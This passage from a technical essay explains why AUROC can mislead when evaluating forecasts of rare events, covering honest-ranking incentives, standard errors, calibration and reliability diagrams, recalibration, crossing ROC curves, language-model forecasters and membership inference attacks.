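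AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which can also be a drawback. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on tools that predict violence, gives figures for a tool with an AUROC of 0.70. Of the people it flags as high-risk, about 70% go on to be violent when the base rate is 50%, about 25% when it is 10%, and about 10% when it is 3%. A judge deciding whether to detain someone needs to know which of these percentages applies, but the AUROC is the same in all three cases.

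### Whether honest ranking pays

A fixed threshold of 0.5 gave A a reason to exaggerate. Exaggerating every forecast by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change AUROC, but a forecaster might still gain by changing the order. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, worked out when a forecaster maximizes its expected AUROC by ranking cases by the probabilities it believes.

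Honest ranking is the best strategy if the outcomes are independent of one another or if the forecaster knows in advance how many events there will be. Byrne's example of the second case is a forecasting competition on social networks whose organizers told entrants that exactly half of 8,960 outcomes were positive.

Byrne gives a counterexample with four cases whose outcomes are linked. Either cases 1 and 2 are both events (probability 1/2), or case 3 is the only event (7/16), or case 4 is the only event (1/16). The four cases therefore have event probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 7/16 and 1/16. An honest forecaster ranks cases 1 and 2 joint first, then case 3, then case 4. The alternative ranking moves case 3 to the top.

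| Events | Probability | AUROC of honest ranking | AUROC with case 3 on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Case 3 only | 7/16 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Case 4 only | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected AUROC | | 31/48 (0.646) | 33/48 (0.688) |

The dishonest ranking scores higher because AUROC divides the points by the number of pairs, which depends on how many events happen. If case 3 is the only event, there are three pairs and each is worth 1/3. If cases 1 and 2 are events, there are four pairs and each is worth 1/4. Ranking case 3 above one more case adds 7/16 × 1/3 = 7/48 on average, while doing the same for case 1 adds 1/2 × 1/4 = 6/48. Byrne proves that without the division, honest ranking always gets the most points on average. In this example, the honest ranking averages 39/16 points and the alternative averages 37/16.

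Rare events can be linked in a similar way if one triggers others or a single shock causes several. Suppose a forecaster ranks 100 countries by their risk of a coup next year. There is a 10% chance that a regional crisis brings coups in three neighboring countries, and an 8% chance that there is instead a single coup in a fourth country elsewhere. Otherwise there are no coups. Each of the three neighbors is riskier than the fourth country, so an honest forecaster ranks them above it. But in years with at least one coup, the honest ranking has an average AUROC of 0.987, while a ranking that puts the fourth country first averages 0.994. The fourth country's coup counts for more because it alone determines the AUROC for its year, whereas each of the neighbors' coups contributes only a third of theirs.

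Not every common shock causes this problem. Byrne shows that honest ranking is still best if the outcomes are independent once the shock is known and the shock never changes which cases are riskier than others. For example, a jump in world food prices would not cause the problem if it raised the risk of a coup everywhere and kept the countries in the same risk order. The regional crisis does cause it, because it moves its three countries from the bottom of that order to the top.

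It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Beger and colleagues combined seven models to forecast irregular leadership changes, and their "contagion" model received 68% of the weight. This suggests these events may be linked across countries, although the weight shows only that the model was useful for prediction. The gains from dishonest ranking are also small. In another of Byrne's examples, a forecaster is unsure which of two models of the world is right, and the models disagree about which cases are riskier. The honest ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.496, and the reverse ranking has 0.504. Byrne describes the links in both examples as quite extreme. Pooling many years into one AUROC should reduce the problem further, because the total number of events then varies less relative to its size.

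AUROC has a more serious loophole when the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, as with daily solar flare forecasts. Byrne shows that a forecaster with no information can then get an AUROC of exactly 1 by always placing the next forecast above those for all past non-events and below those for all past events. For example, forecasts of 0.10 on a day with no flare, then 0.20 on a day with one, 0.15 on a day without and 0.17 on a day with one rank both flare days above both quiet days. The trick is easy to spot because the forecasts soon fall within an ever narrower range.

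### How few events make AUROC uncertain

A high AUROC can be partly luck when there are few events. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error, the typical size of the error from having a limited sample. With an AUROC of $A$, $n_1$ events and $n_0$ non-events,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random events both rank above one random non-event, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random event ranks above two random non-events. Hanley and McNeil found that the approximations $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ work well for forecasts with many different distributions.

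For an AUROC of 0.90, $Q_1$ is 0.818 and $Q_2$ is 0.853. With 10 events among 1,000 cases,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 9 \times 0.0082 + 989 \times 0.0426}{10 \times 990}} \approx 0.065$$

With 100 events among 10,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.021. Calculating $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ directly from A's forecasts instead gives 0.019.

When non-events far outnumber events, the last term in the numerator is much larger than the others, and the formula reduces to roughly

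$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{Q_2 - A^2}{n_1}}$$

When events are rare, the number of non-events hardly affects the standard error of AUROC. With 10 events among 100,000 cases, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.065, so it is compatible with a true value from about 0.77 to nearly 1. The uncertainty is about the same for a data set with thousands of country-months but only 10 coups. With 100 events, the range is about 0.86 to 0.94.

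Simulations support the pattern but suggest that the formula overestimates the standard error. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* reports standard errors of 0.036, 0.026 and 0.018 for 50, 100 and 200 events, with a true AUROC of 0.72 and a base rate of 10%. The formula gives 0.042 for 50 events.

*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses an even more cautious rule, under which the standard error of AUROC is at most about $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, where $N$ is the smaller of the number of events and the number of non-events. That gives a limit of 0.079 for 40 events and 0.041 for 150. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) suggests at least 50 events and 50 non-events, but adds that the right number depends heavily on how much certainty the evaluator wants.

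Detecting a difference between two forecasters takes more data. By Hanley and McNeil's calculation, a study needs 176 events and 176 non-events for each forecaster to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90. At a base rate of 1%, finding 176 events takes about 17,600 cases. These numbers assume that the forecasters work on separate cases. Forecasters who rank the same cases, as A, B and C do, need fewer, because an event that is hard for one of them is usually hard for the others.

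### Why evaluators choose AUROC

Beger and colleagues chose AUROC because they considered any threshold arbitrary. Their highest forecast for any country in any month was 46%, so the usual threshold of 0.5 would have produced no alarms. In their test period, a threshold of 0.01 caught 3 of the 11 leadership changes with 39 false alarms, while 0.0025 caught 9 with 929 false alarms, and nothing in the forecasts favored one threshold over the other.

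This reason is weaker when the forecaster knows who will use the forecasts. The Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA funds, sponsored this project and could perhaps have told the forecasters how many false alarms it would accept for each leadership change caught. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, although Beger and colleagues describe it as showing the trade-off between recall and precision. At the lower threshold, only about 1% of the alarms were correct, and a reader could not learn that from the curve without knowing the base rate.

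The combined forecast had an AUROC of 0.839 on the test months, against 0.820 for the best of the seven models. With only about ten events, the standard error is about 0.08, so the lead could easily be luck, even allowing for the models having forecast the same months. Grouping the months into years raised the AUROC to 0.959, which shows that AUROCs for different kinds of cases are not comparable.

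Weather services also use ROC curves. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, a set of conference slides by Gneiting, Vogel and Walz (2019), reports that one of ECMWF's supplementary headline scores uses AUROC to assess forecasts of extreme wind, and that the World Meteorological Organization requires ROC curves for checking long-range temperature forecasts.

Language models have given AUROC a new use. Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-R1*, trained a family of language models on hospital records and tested them on 18 questions about risk, such as whether a patient would die in the hospital. A language model assigns a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Liao and colleagues asked each question in yes-or-no form and converted the scores $s$ for "yes" and "no" into a probability:

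$$p = \frac{e^{s_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{s_{\text{yes}}} + e^{s_{\text{no}}}}$$

Liao and colleagues scored the models' event probabilities by AUROC because it covers all thresholds and medical data often contain few events. The largest model had an average AUROC of 0.9523, compared with 0.8245 for the next best model, Qwen3-235B. They used F1 for tasks where the models gave sets of labels rather than probabilities, such as listing a patient's likely diagnoses.

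This is a sensible way to compare how well language models rank patients, and it is much more informative than taking only a yes or no answer. The conversion to a probability doesn't affect the AUROC, though, because the probability always rises with the difference $s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}}$, and ranking patients by either gives the same order.

Some researchers treat AUROC as a test of the probabilities themselves. Yoon and colleagues chose it because they wanted "precise probability estimation", although they also explain that it measures ranking. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) asks language models for the probability of default and describes this as a direct test of the models as "probability regressors". It reports AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, both of which use only the ranking of the probabilities.

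Such a test fails because AUROC is the same for A's calibrated forecasts and B's inflated ones. Dividing all of A's forecasts by 1,000, so that its top group got 0.02% instead of 20%, would not change the score either.

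## Calibration, which AUROC cannot detect, and the plots that show it

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 5% of the cases given 5% are events. Dimitriadis and colleagues state the condition formally. Let $X$ be the forecast and $Y$ the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event. The forecasts are calibrated if

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=x) = x$$

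for every value $x$ that the forecaster uses. Discrimination, which AUROC measures, is a different property, and a forecaster can have either one without the other.

Someone who forecasts the base rate of 0.01 for all 10,000 cases in the running example is perfectly calibrated, because 1% of those cases are events. But every event ties with every non-event, so the AUROC is 0.5, and a user can only act on every case or on none. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* calls such a forecast perfectly calibrated but useless for decisions. Forecaster B has the opposite problem, with an AUROC of 0.901 but events in only 20% of the cases given a probability of 0.80.

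Calibration is therefore a poor target on its own. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that measuring it can penalize useful forecasting. For example, the base-rate forecaster would score better on calibration than anyone who ranks cases well but states slightly wrong probabilities.

### What it costs to trust B

A and B have the same ROC curve, because each point on A's curve is also on B's at a threshold four times higher.

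| Cases with alarms | A's threshold | B's threshold | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 200 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.40 |
| Top 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.093 | 0.80 |
| Top 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.193 | 0.90 |
| All 10,000 | 0.00125 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |

The curve doesn't show the thresholds, so A and B look the same on it. The difference matters to a user who takes the probabilities at face value. Suppose a miss is as bad as nine false alarms. The cost rule then gives a threshold of 1/(1+9), or 0.10.

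| Choice | Alarms | False alarms | Misses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on A's forecasts | 200 | 160 | 60 | 160 + 9 × 60 = 700 |
| Act on B's forecasts | 1,000 | 920 | 20 | 920 + 9 × 20 = 1,100 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 100 | 9 × 100 = 900 |

This user would do better to ignore B than to trust it. The harm comes from the 800 cases that B puts at 0.20. That forecast is above the user's threshold, so trusting B means acting on them, but their true rate is 0.05, which is too low for acting to be worthwhile.

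Some users lose nothing by trusting B. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* points out that a forecast supports the best decisions at a threshold as long as the cases forecast above the threshold are riskier than it and the cases forecast below are less risky. A user for whom a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms has a threshold of about 0.048 and would act on the same 1,000 cases with either forecaster. But B meets this condition only for a few narrow ranges of thresholds, and a forecaster who publishes for many users can't know whether their thresholds fall in those ranges.

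### A chest X-ray model that raised almost no alarms

AUROC does not show how forecasts will perform at a particular threshold. *MIRROR* (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, 2026) describes a system that looks for 14 findings in chest X-rays, tested on 12,000 X-rays in which the findings had base rates from 0.2% to 17.5%. The average AUROC was 0.729, but at the default threshold of 0.5 the system made no positive predictions for 11 of the findings, and the average F1 was 0.031. One of the 11 was cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, which had an AUROC of 0.830.

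Nagarajan and Venkatapathy conclude that the model learned to rank patients on every finding, and that the failure comes from the threshold and the calibration of the scores. They recommend using held-out data to choose a separate threshold for each finding, instead of building a larger network.

The threshold is clearly part of the problem, but the lack of alarms is weak evidence about calibration. Only 2.7% of the X-rays showed cardiomegaly, so a calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.830 might well never reach 0.5, and A never does. The model's average calibration error of 0.018 is not clearly small, because the average base rate was only 5.2%. For edema, at 1.8%, a model that always forecast 0 would also have an error of 0.018. The probabilities could be roughly right or badly wrong, and a plot of forecasts against outcomes for each finding would show which.

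*Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) reports a similar result. At a threshold of 0.5, its model predicted almost no cases of help-seeking within a year. Lowering the threshold to the base rate of 6.0% caught most of the people who did seek help, but also produced many false alarms. The paper gives this as a reason to use a ranking score as its main measure. That is reasonable for comparing models, but the paper also warns in its calibration analysis that a model can rank users well and still give inaccurate probabilities, which a ranking score would not reveal.

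### How to draw a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots how often events happened against how often the forecaster said they would. The usual method has three steps:

1. Sort the cases into bins by forecast, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
2. For each bin, calculate the mean forecast and the share of cases that were events.
3. Plot the share of events on the vertical axis against the mean forecast on the horizontal axis.

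Points for calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal mean that the forecasts were too high. A's four points are all on it, while B's are at (0.80, 0.20), (0.20, 0.05), (0.04, 0.01) and (0.005, 0.00125), so each of B's forecasts is four times the observed frequency.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between the two quantities, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

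$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{mean forecast}_b - \text{share of events}_b\,\right|$$

For B this is (200 × 0.60 + 800 × 0.15 + 1,000 × 0.03 + 8,000 × 0.00375)/10,000, or 0.03.

A and B use only four values, so their bins are obvious. Most forecasters give nearly every case a different probability, so the evaluator has to choose the bins. A set of seven cases shows how much the choice can matter.

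| Forecast | Event? | Share after first merges | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Yes | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| 0.10 | No | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| 0.20 | Yes | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| 0.30 | No | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| 0.40 | No | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| 0.70 | Yes | 1 | 1 |

With bins of width 0.25, the lowest bin has four cases, two events and forecasts that add up to 0.37, so the forecasts are much too low. The next bin has two cases, no events and forecasts that add up to 0.70, so they are too high. The remaining case adds an error of 0.30, and the ECE is (1.63 + 0.70 + 0.30)/7, or 0.38. With bins of width 0.5, the first six cases share a bin, their errors partly cancel, and the ECE falls to (0.93 + 0.30)/7, or 0.18. Merging bins can never raise the ECE, so an evaluator who wants a low ECE can use fewer bins.

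This problem also occurs with real data. In a 2020 paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents an interactive tool for these plots, describes the same instability and notes that opposite errors within a bin often cancel. Arrieta-Ibarra et al. wrote in a 2022 review, quoted in a later paper by Dimitriadis and colleagues, that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results".

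Dimitriadis and colleagues proposed CORP, a method that chooses the bins automatically. It assumes only that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of an event, and it uses the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm. The algorithm begins with every case in its own group, so each group's share of events is 0 or 1. Whenever a group has a larger share than the group with the next-higher forecasts, the algorithm merges the two, and it continues until the shares never fall as the forecast rises.

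In the table, the case at 0.05 was an event and the case at 0.10 was not, so they merge into a group with an event share of 1/2. The event at 0.20 merges with the non-events at 0.30 and 0.40, giving a share of 1/3. The group with lower forecasts now has the higher share, so the two groups merge, and all five cases have a share of 2/5. The diagram plots each forecast against its final share, and each flat stretch, such as the one from 0.05 to 0.40, is a bin.

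Dimitriadis and colleagues show that no other set of bins whose event shares increase with the forecast gives recalibrated forecasts that score better on the same data. The method avoids an arbitrary choice of bins, but its estimates are still uncertain because the final share of 1, for the forecast of 0.70, comes from a single case.

### What is hard about rare events

Forecasts of rare events are mostly near zero, so most of a standard reliability diagram is empty. Three of A's four groups fall in the lowest 5% of the horizontal axis. B forecasts 0.04 for a group whose true share is 0.01, which overstates the risk fourfold, but the error of 3 percentage points is hardly visible. Logarithmic axes fix this because equal distances on them represent equal ratios, so all four of B's points are the same distance from the diagonal. However, they can't show a group with no events, because the logarithm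 of 0 is undefined.

A histogram of the forecasts, placed under the diagram, shows how many cases each part of the curve is based on. For A, it would show that the lowest group has 8,000 of the 10,000 cases and the highest has only 200.

In a calibration plot, wide bins hide differences among low forecasts, while narrow bins leave too few cases among high ones. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) starts with 101 narrow bins and merges them until each has enough forecasts, but never makes a bin wider than 0.1. It also plots each point at the bin's mean forecast instead of its midpoint. This matters for rare events. If a bin runs from 0 to 0.1 and its mean forecast is 0.004, plotting the point at 0.05 would make calibrated forecasts look more than ten times too high.

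A bin with many cases still gives only a rough estimate of the event rate if few of them are events. A's group at 0.01 has 1,000 cases but only 10 events, so its true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Beger and Ward's coup test had 18 events, so four bins would average four or five events each.

Uncertainty bands show which departures from the diagonal could be due to chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe two kinds. To draw a consistency band, the evaluator simulates outcomes as if the forecasts were calibrated, redraws the curve each time and shades the region where 90% of the simulated curves fall. If the observed curve falls outside the band, the departure is hard to attribute to chance. A confidence band surrounds the observed curve and shows which true event rates are compatible with it.

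Both methods assume that the cases are independent or at least interchangeable, which is doubtful when one coup or storm makes another more likely. To allow for this, Loveday and colleagues resample blocks of neighboring forecasts instead of single ones. They used 1,000 such resamples to compute 95% bands for three weather forecasting systems, and found that all three generally gave probabilities that were too high.

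The simplest check uses no bins. It compares the mean forecast with the base rate or, equivalently, the sum of the forecasts with the number of events. There were 100 events, and A's forecasts add up to 100 while B's add up to 400. Chance might move the number of events by 10 or 20, so this check is enough to show that B is miscalibrated, and it works with far fewer events than a full diagram needs. It can't show that forecasts are calibrated, because errors among high forecasts can offset errors among low ones.

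Schmitt (2026), in *Algorithmic Monitoring*, reports AUROC and calibration error for four models that forecast whether the US stock market will be under stress in the next month. Stress followed in 15.9% of the 239 test months, and the models' mean forecasts ranged from 16.7% to 22.7%. A random forest had the lowest AUROC, 0.727, but also the smallest calibration error, 0.037. Schmitt's preferred model had the highest AUROC, 0.800, and a calibration error of 0.062. With only 38 stress months, these differences are uncertain, but they show that choosing a model by AUROC can mean choosing worse-calibrated probabilities.

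Expected calibration error (ECE) is a weak measure for rare events because it measures absolute rather than relative error. Forecaster B overstates every risk fourfold but has an ECE of only 0.03. A forecaster who always said 0 would have an even lower ECE of 0.01.

### Is miscalibration cheap to repair?

Defenders of AUROC reply, with good reason, that miscalibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Applying PAV to B's forecasts replaces 0.80 with 0.20, 0.20 with 0.05, 0.04 with 0.01 and 0.005 with 0.00125, which makes them identical to A's. No such correction could give a good ranking to a forecaster who can't tell risky cases from safe ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues say that ROC curves show potential predictive ability, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* says that AUROC measures the performance of an ideally calibrated version of the model. On this view, an evaluator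 should pick the forecaster with the best ranking and then correct its probabilities.

A common correction is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to past forecasts and outcomes:

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $a$ is positive, Platt scaling keeps forecasts in the same order, so, as *CaliPPer* (2026) notes, it can't change AUROC. PAV can change AUROC because merging groups creates ties, though the change is usually small with plenty of data. Merging fills in the dents in the ROC curve, so AUROC can't fall on the data that PAV was fitted to. In the seven-case example it rises from 7/12 to 9/12, but most of that gain is overfitting, because PAV was fitted to the same outcomes.

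Several recent studies support the reply, although none of them concerns rare events. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested how well language models forecast whether cancer trials would be completed, as about three quarters were. One model, DeepSeek, answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score, an error measure for probabilities, was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from always forecasting the base rate. Platt scaling cut it to 0.148. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also found that Platt scaling improved language-model forecasts, and that isotonic regression, the method behind PAV, helped less, probably because Platt scaling fits only two numbers and so needs fewer past outcomes.

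Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models to judge biological hypotheses from experimental results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than a base-rate forecaster's. Platt scaling corrected most of the miscalibration. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two fields of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over but its ranking ability did not. This is only limited evidence that calibration is easier than ranking, because exactly half of the hypotheses in every field were true by design, so the model was never tested on a new base rate.

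Recalibration is harder for rare events because there are fewer past events to fit it to. Suppose B's record had only 1,000 past cases, with the same mix as before. The lowest group would have 800 cases and one expected event, with a 37% chance of having none. If it had none, PAV would set the group's forecast to 0, and nobody would act on those cases, however harmful a missed event would be. In the full data, that group contains a tenth of all events.

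When cases share an outcome, the record contains less independent evidence than its length suggests. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) recalibrated each forecast with Platt scaling fitted to all the others in the record, and cautions that its results may be optimistic because those others could include forecasts on the same question. Recalibration can also fall short when it is done properly, using only past data. Schmitt refitted Platt scaling this way every month, but one of the recalibrated models, based on gradient boosting, still had a larger calibration error (0.071) than Schmitt's preferred model had without recalibration.

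A correction also stops working when the base rate changes, and AUROC does not detect this. In the earlier example with ten times as many events, A's AUROC stayed at 0.901, but its probabilities were no longer right. The group at 0.20 had 400 events and 160 non-events, so its true rate was 71%.

If the forecasts still have the same distribution among events and among non-events, a simple formula adjusts them to a new base rate. With an old base rate $b_0$ and a new one $b_1$,

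$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b_1/(1-b_1)}{b_0/(1-b_0)}$$

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, forecast sudden jumps in Australian electricity prices within the next 24 hours. The base rate was 14.0% in their development data from 2022 to 2024, but 1.56% in the test period from August to October 2026. By the formula, a forecast of 0.50 that was calibrated in the first period should be about 0.09 in the second.

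However, the formula requires the new base rate, which forecasters can estimate only from new events, and Lin and colleagues had five new spikes in two months. Whether the formula gives the right forecast also depends on why the base rate changed. If the risk doubled in each of A's groups, the right forecast for the top group would be 0.40, but the formula would give 0.34. Forecasters of coups or price spikes may need years of events to tell why the base rate changed, and it can change again in the meantime.

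### Language-model forecasts of rare events

Most studies of language model calibration use questions with fairly common outcomes, and their results disagree. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models were less well calibrated on prediction-market questions than typical superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that all the models it selected were better calibrated than the market on 1,367 events, but 76% of those events were sports.

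In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied a rarer event, an AI system solving an open mathematics problem. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. They excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model solved 9 of the other 87, with computer-checked proofs. The last column below shows the result of applying the PAV rule to the bands.

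| Forecast | Problems | Solved | Mean forecast | Share solved | Share after PAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.333 |

The mean forecast was 0.617, but the share of problems solved was 0.103. The forecasts implied about 54 solutions and there were 9, a gap that chance can't explain. The AUROC was 0.714, and Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are useful for choosing which problems to attempt but badly wrong as probabilities. They are right about the probabilities, but the ranking is less certain because there were so few successes. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.10, so the true AUROC could be anywhere from just above 0.5 to about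 0.9.

The model kept only conjectures that it rated at 50% or more, which probably widened the gap, because selecting for high ratings favors conjectures it had overrated. The study therefore does not show how the model would do on problems it considered unlikely. Recalibration would lower the highest forecasts to about 0.33, but that figure comes from three solved problems out of nine.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked language models to forecast quantities, such as weekly measles cases in US states from 1928 to 1962, by giving a range of percentiles. The outcome should exceed the 90th percentile only 10% of the time. More capable models did better when forecasting two weeks ahead but worse at 16 and 20 weeks. This was mainly because they extended the early growth of an outbreak and set the 90th percentile too high, which overstated the chance of a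 very large outbreak. Scores based on one conventional threshold did not show this decline, so an evaluator interested in rare, severe outbreaks would have to check the forecasts for outbreaks of that size.

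## Equal AUROC, different performance at the thresholds in use

Recalibration would turn B's forecasts into A's, but it doesn't help choose between A and C, because both are already calibrated. AUROC doesn't help either, because A and C have the same pair count.

| C's forecast | Non-events | Events ranked above them | Events tied with them | Points per non-event | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
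| 0.50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 1,250 |
| 0.022 | 1,800 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 126,000 |
| 0.0012 | 8,050 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 764,750 |
| Total | 9,900 | | | | 892,000 |

That is an AUROC of 0.901 for each forecaster, out of 990,000 pairs. But a user who can follow up only some of the cases would get very different results from the two. The next table gives the average number of events caught when alarms go to the highest forecasts first, with cases chosen at random within a group.

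| Alarms | Events A catches | Events C catches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 50 |
| 200 | 40 | 52 |
| 500 | 55 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 70 |
| 1,480 | 85 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 90 | 90 |

An aid agency with staff for 100 cases should use C, because it would catch 50 events and A would catch 20. A hospital that has to catch 80 of the 100 events should use A, because it would need 1,000 alarms and C would need about 1,480.

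The two ROC curves cross. C's curve is higher up to a false positive rate of about 0.057, or about 630 alarms. A's is higher from there to about 0.18, and after that C's is higher by less than one event. The areas between the curves cancel exactly, so the AUROCs are equal. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) expects such crossings to be common because people mostly compare models of similar quality. Hand cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues, in which a single model had the best curve throughout on only one of ten data sets.

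When two calibrated forecasters' ROC curves cross, neither forecaster is better for every user. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the plots of their losses against the user's threshold cross as many times as the ROC curves do. In the example, C has the lower loss when a miss is 1 to 29 times as bad as a false alarm for the user. A has the lower loss for ratios from 29 to 93, and C is better again above 93, by a tiny margin.

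### Where the area comes from

AUROC is recall averaged equally over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, so the range from 0 to 0.01 can add at most 0.01 to the total. C catches half of all events before its false positive rate reaches 0.005, but that part of the curve adds only 0.00125 to its AUROC of 0.892.

At the other end, 759,050 of A's points, or 85%, come from thresholds that produce more than 2,000 alarms. These points mostly reflect how well A separates events from the 8,000 cases it gives the lowest probabilities. Few people looking for 100 events among 10,000 cases could investigate more than a fifth of them. False positive rates above 0.5, the upper half of the range, mean more than 4,950 false alarms.

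### Scores for the low end of the curve

Several scores are computed from only the part of the curve that people use. They differ between A and C, as does average precision, but they don't all rank the same forecaster higher.

| Score | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at a false positive rate of 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
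| Recall at 100 alarms | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Recall at 1,000 alarms | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Partial AUROC up to 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Partial AUROC up to 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Partial AUROC up to 0.20 | 0.703 | 0.702 |

To compute recall at a fixed false positive rate, the evaluator finds the threshold at which, say, 1% of non-events raise alarms and reports the share of events that raise alarms at that threshold. Like AUROC, this score doesn't depend directly on the base rate, but the base rate determines which false positive rates are low enough to be useful. If one case in 10,000 is an event, a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 50% still mean about 20 false alarms for every hit.

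Recall at a fixed number of alarms suits a user who can respond to only that many. Flores and colleagues show that when the numbers of cases and alarms are fixed, recall, precision and the net benefit of acting all rank models in the same order, because each extra hit replaces a false alarm. This recall score is hard to compare across data sets, since 100 alarms are a lot for 1,000 cases and very few for a million.

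Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate. The table divides it by that rate, which gives the average recall over the range. This average still includes thresholds that a particular user would not choose. At a false positive rate of 0.10, A catches 81 events and C catches 71, yet partial AUROC up to 0.10 favors C because C is far ahead at the lowest rates. Raising the limit to 0.20 puts A slightly ahead. Flores and colleagues say that attempts to score only part of the ROC curve have not produced a clear interpretation in terms of decisions.

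An evaluator can also draw the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which spread out the low end as they do in a reliability diagram. The corner of C's curve is half a percent of the way across the plot on ordinary axes, but about two-fifths of the way across on a logarithmic axis from 0.0001 to 1. However, areas on a logarithmic plot no longer mean anything, and a threshold with no false alarms can't be plotted.

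All four remedies require the evaluator to choose an operating region, which AUROC does not. Their estimates can also depend on very few cases. At a false positive rate of 0.001, only ten false alarms set the threshold in the example, and at a rate of 0.00001 it would take 100,000 non-events to expect one false alarm. Recall is also less precise with fewer events. When recall is near 0.5, its standard error is about 0.05 with 100 events but 0.16 with 10. With only 10 events, C would typically catch about five in its top 1% of cases and A about two, and chance could easily hide that difference.

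### Attacks on training data

Researchers who study the privacy of machine learning models have already had this argument. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in a model's training data. Here the cases are records, and the events are the records that were in the training data, called members.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the first seriously breaches the privacy of the people it is always right about, while the second is practically useless.

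AUROC doesn't distinguish such attacks either. Carlini and colleagues put the AUROC of an attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty at about 51%. Counting pairs gives a lower figure, 50.05%, because the other 99.9% of members score higher than nonmembers in only half of their pairs. An attack that does slightly better than chance on everyone can have the same AUROC.

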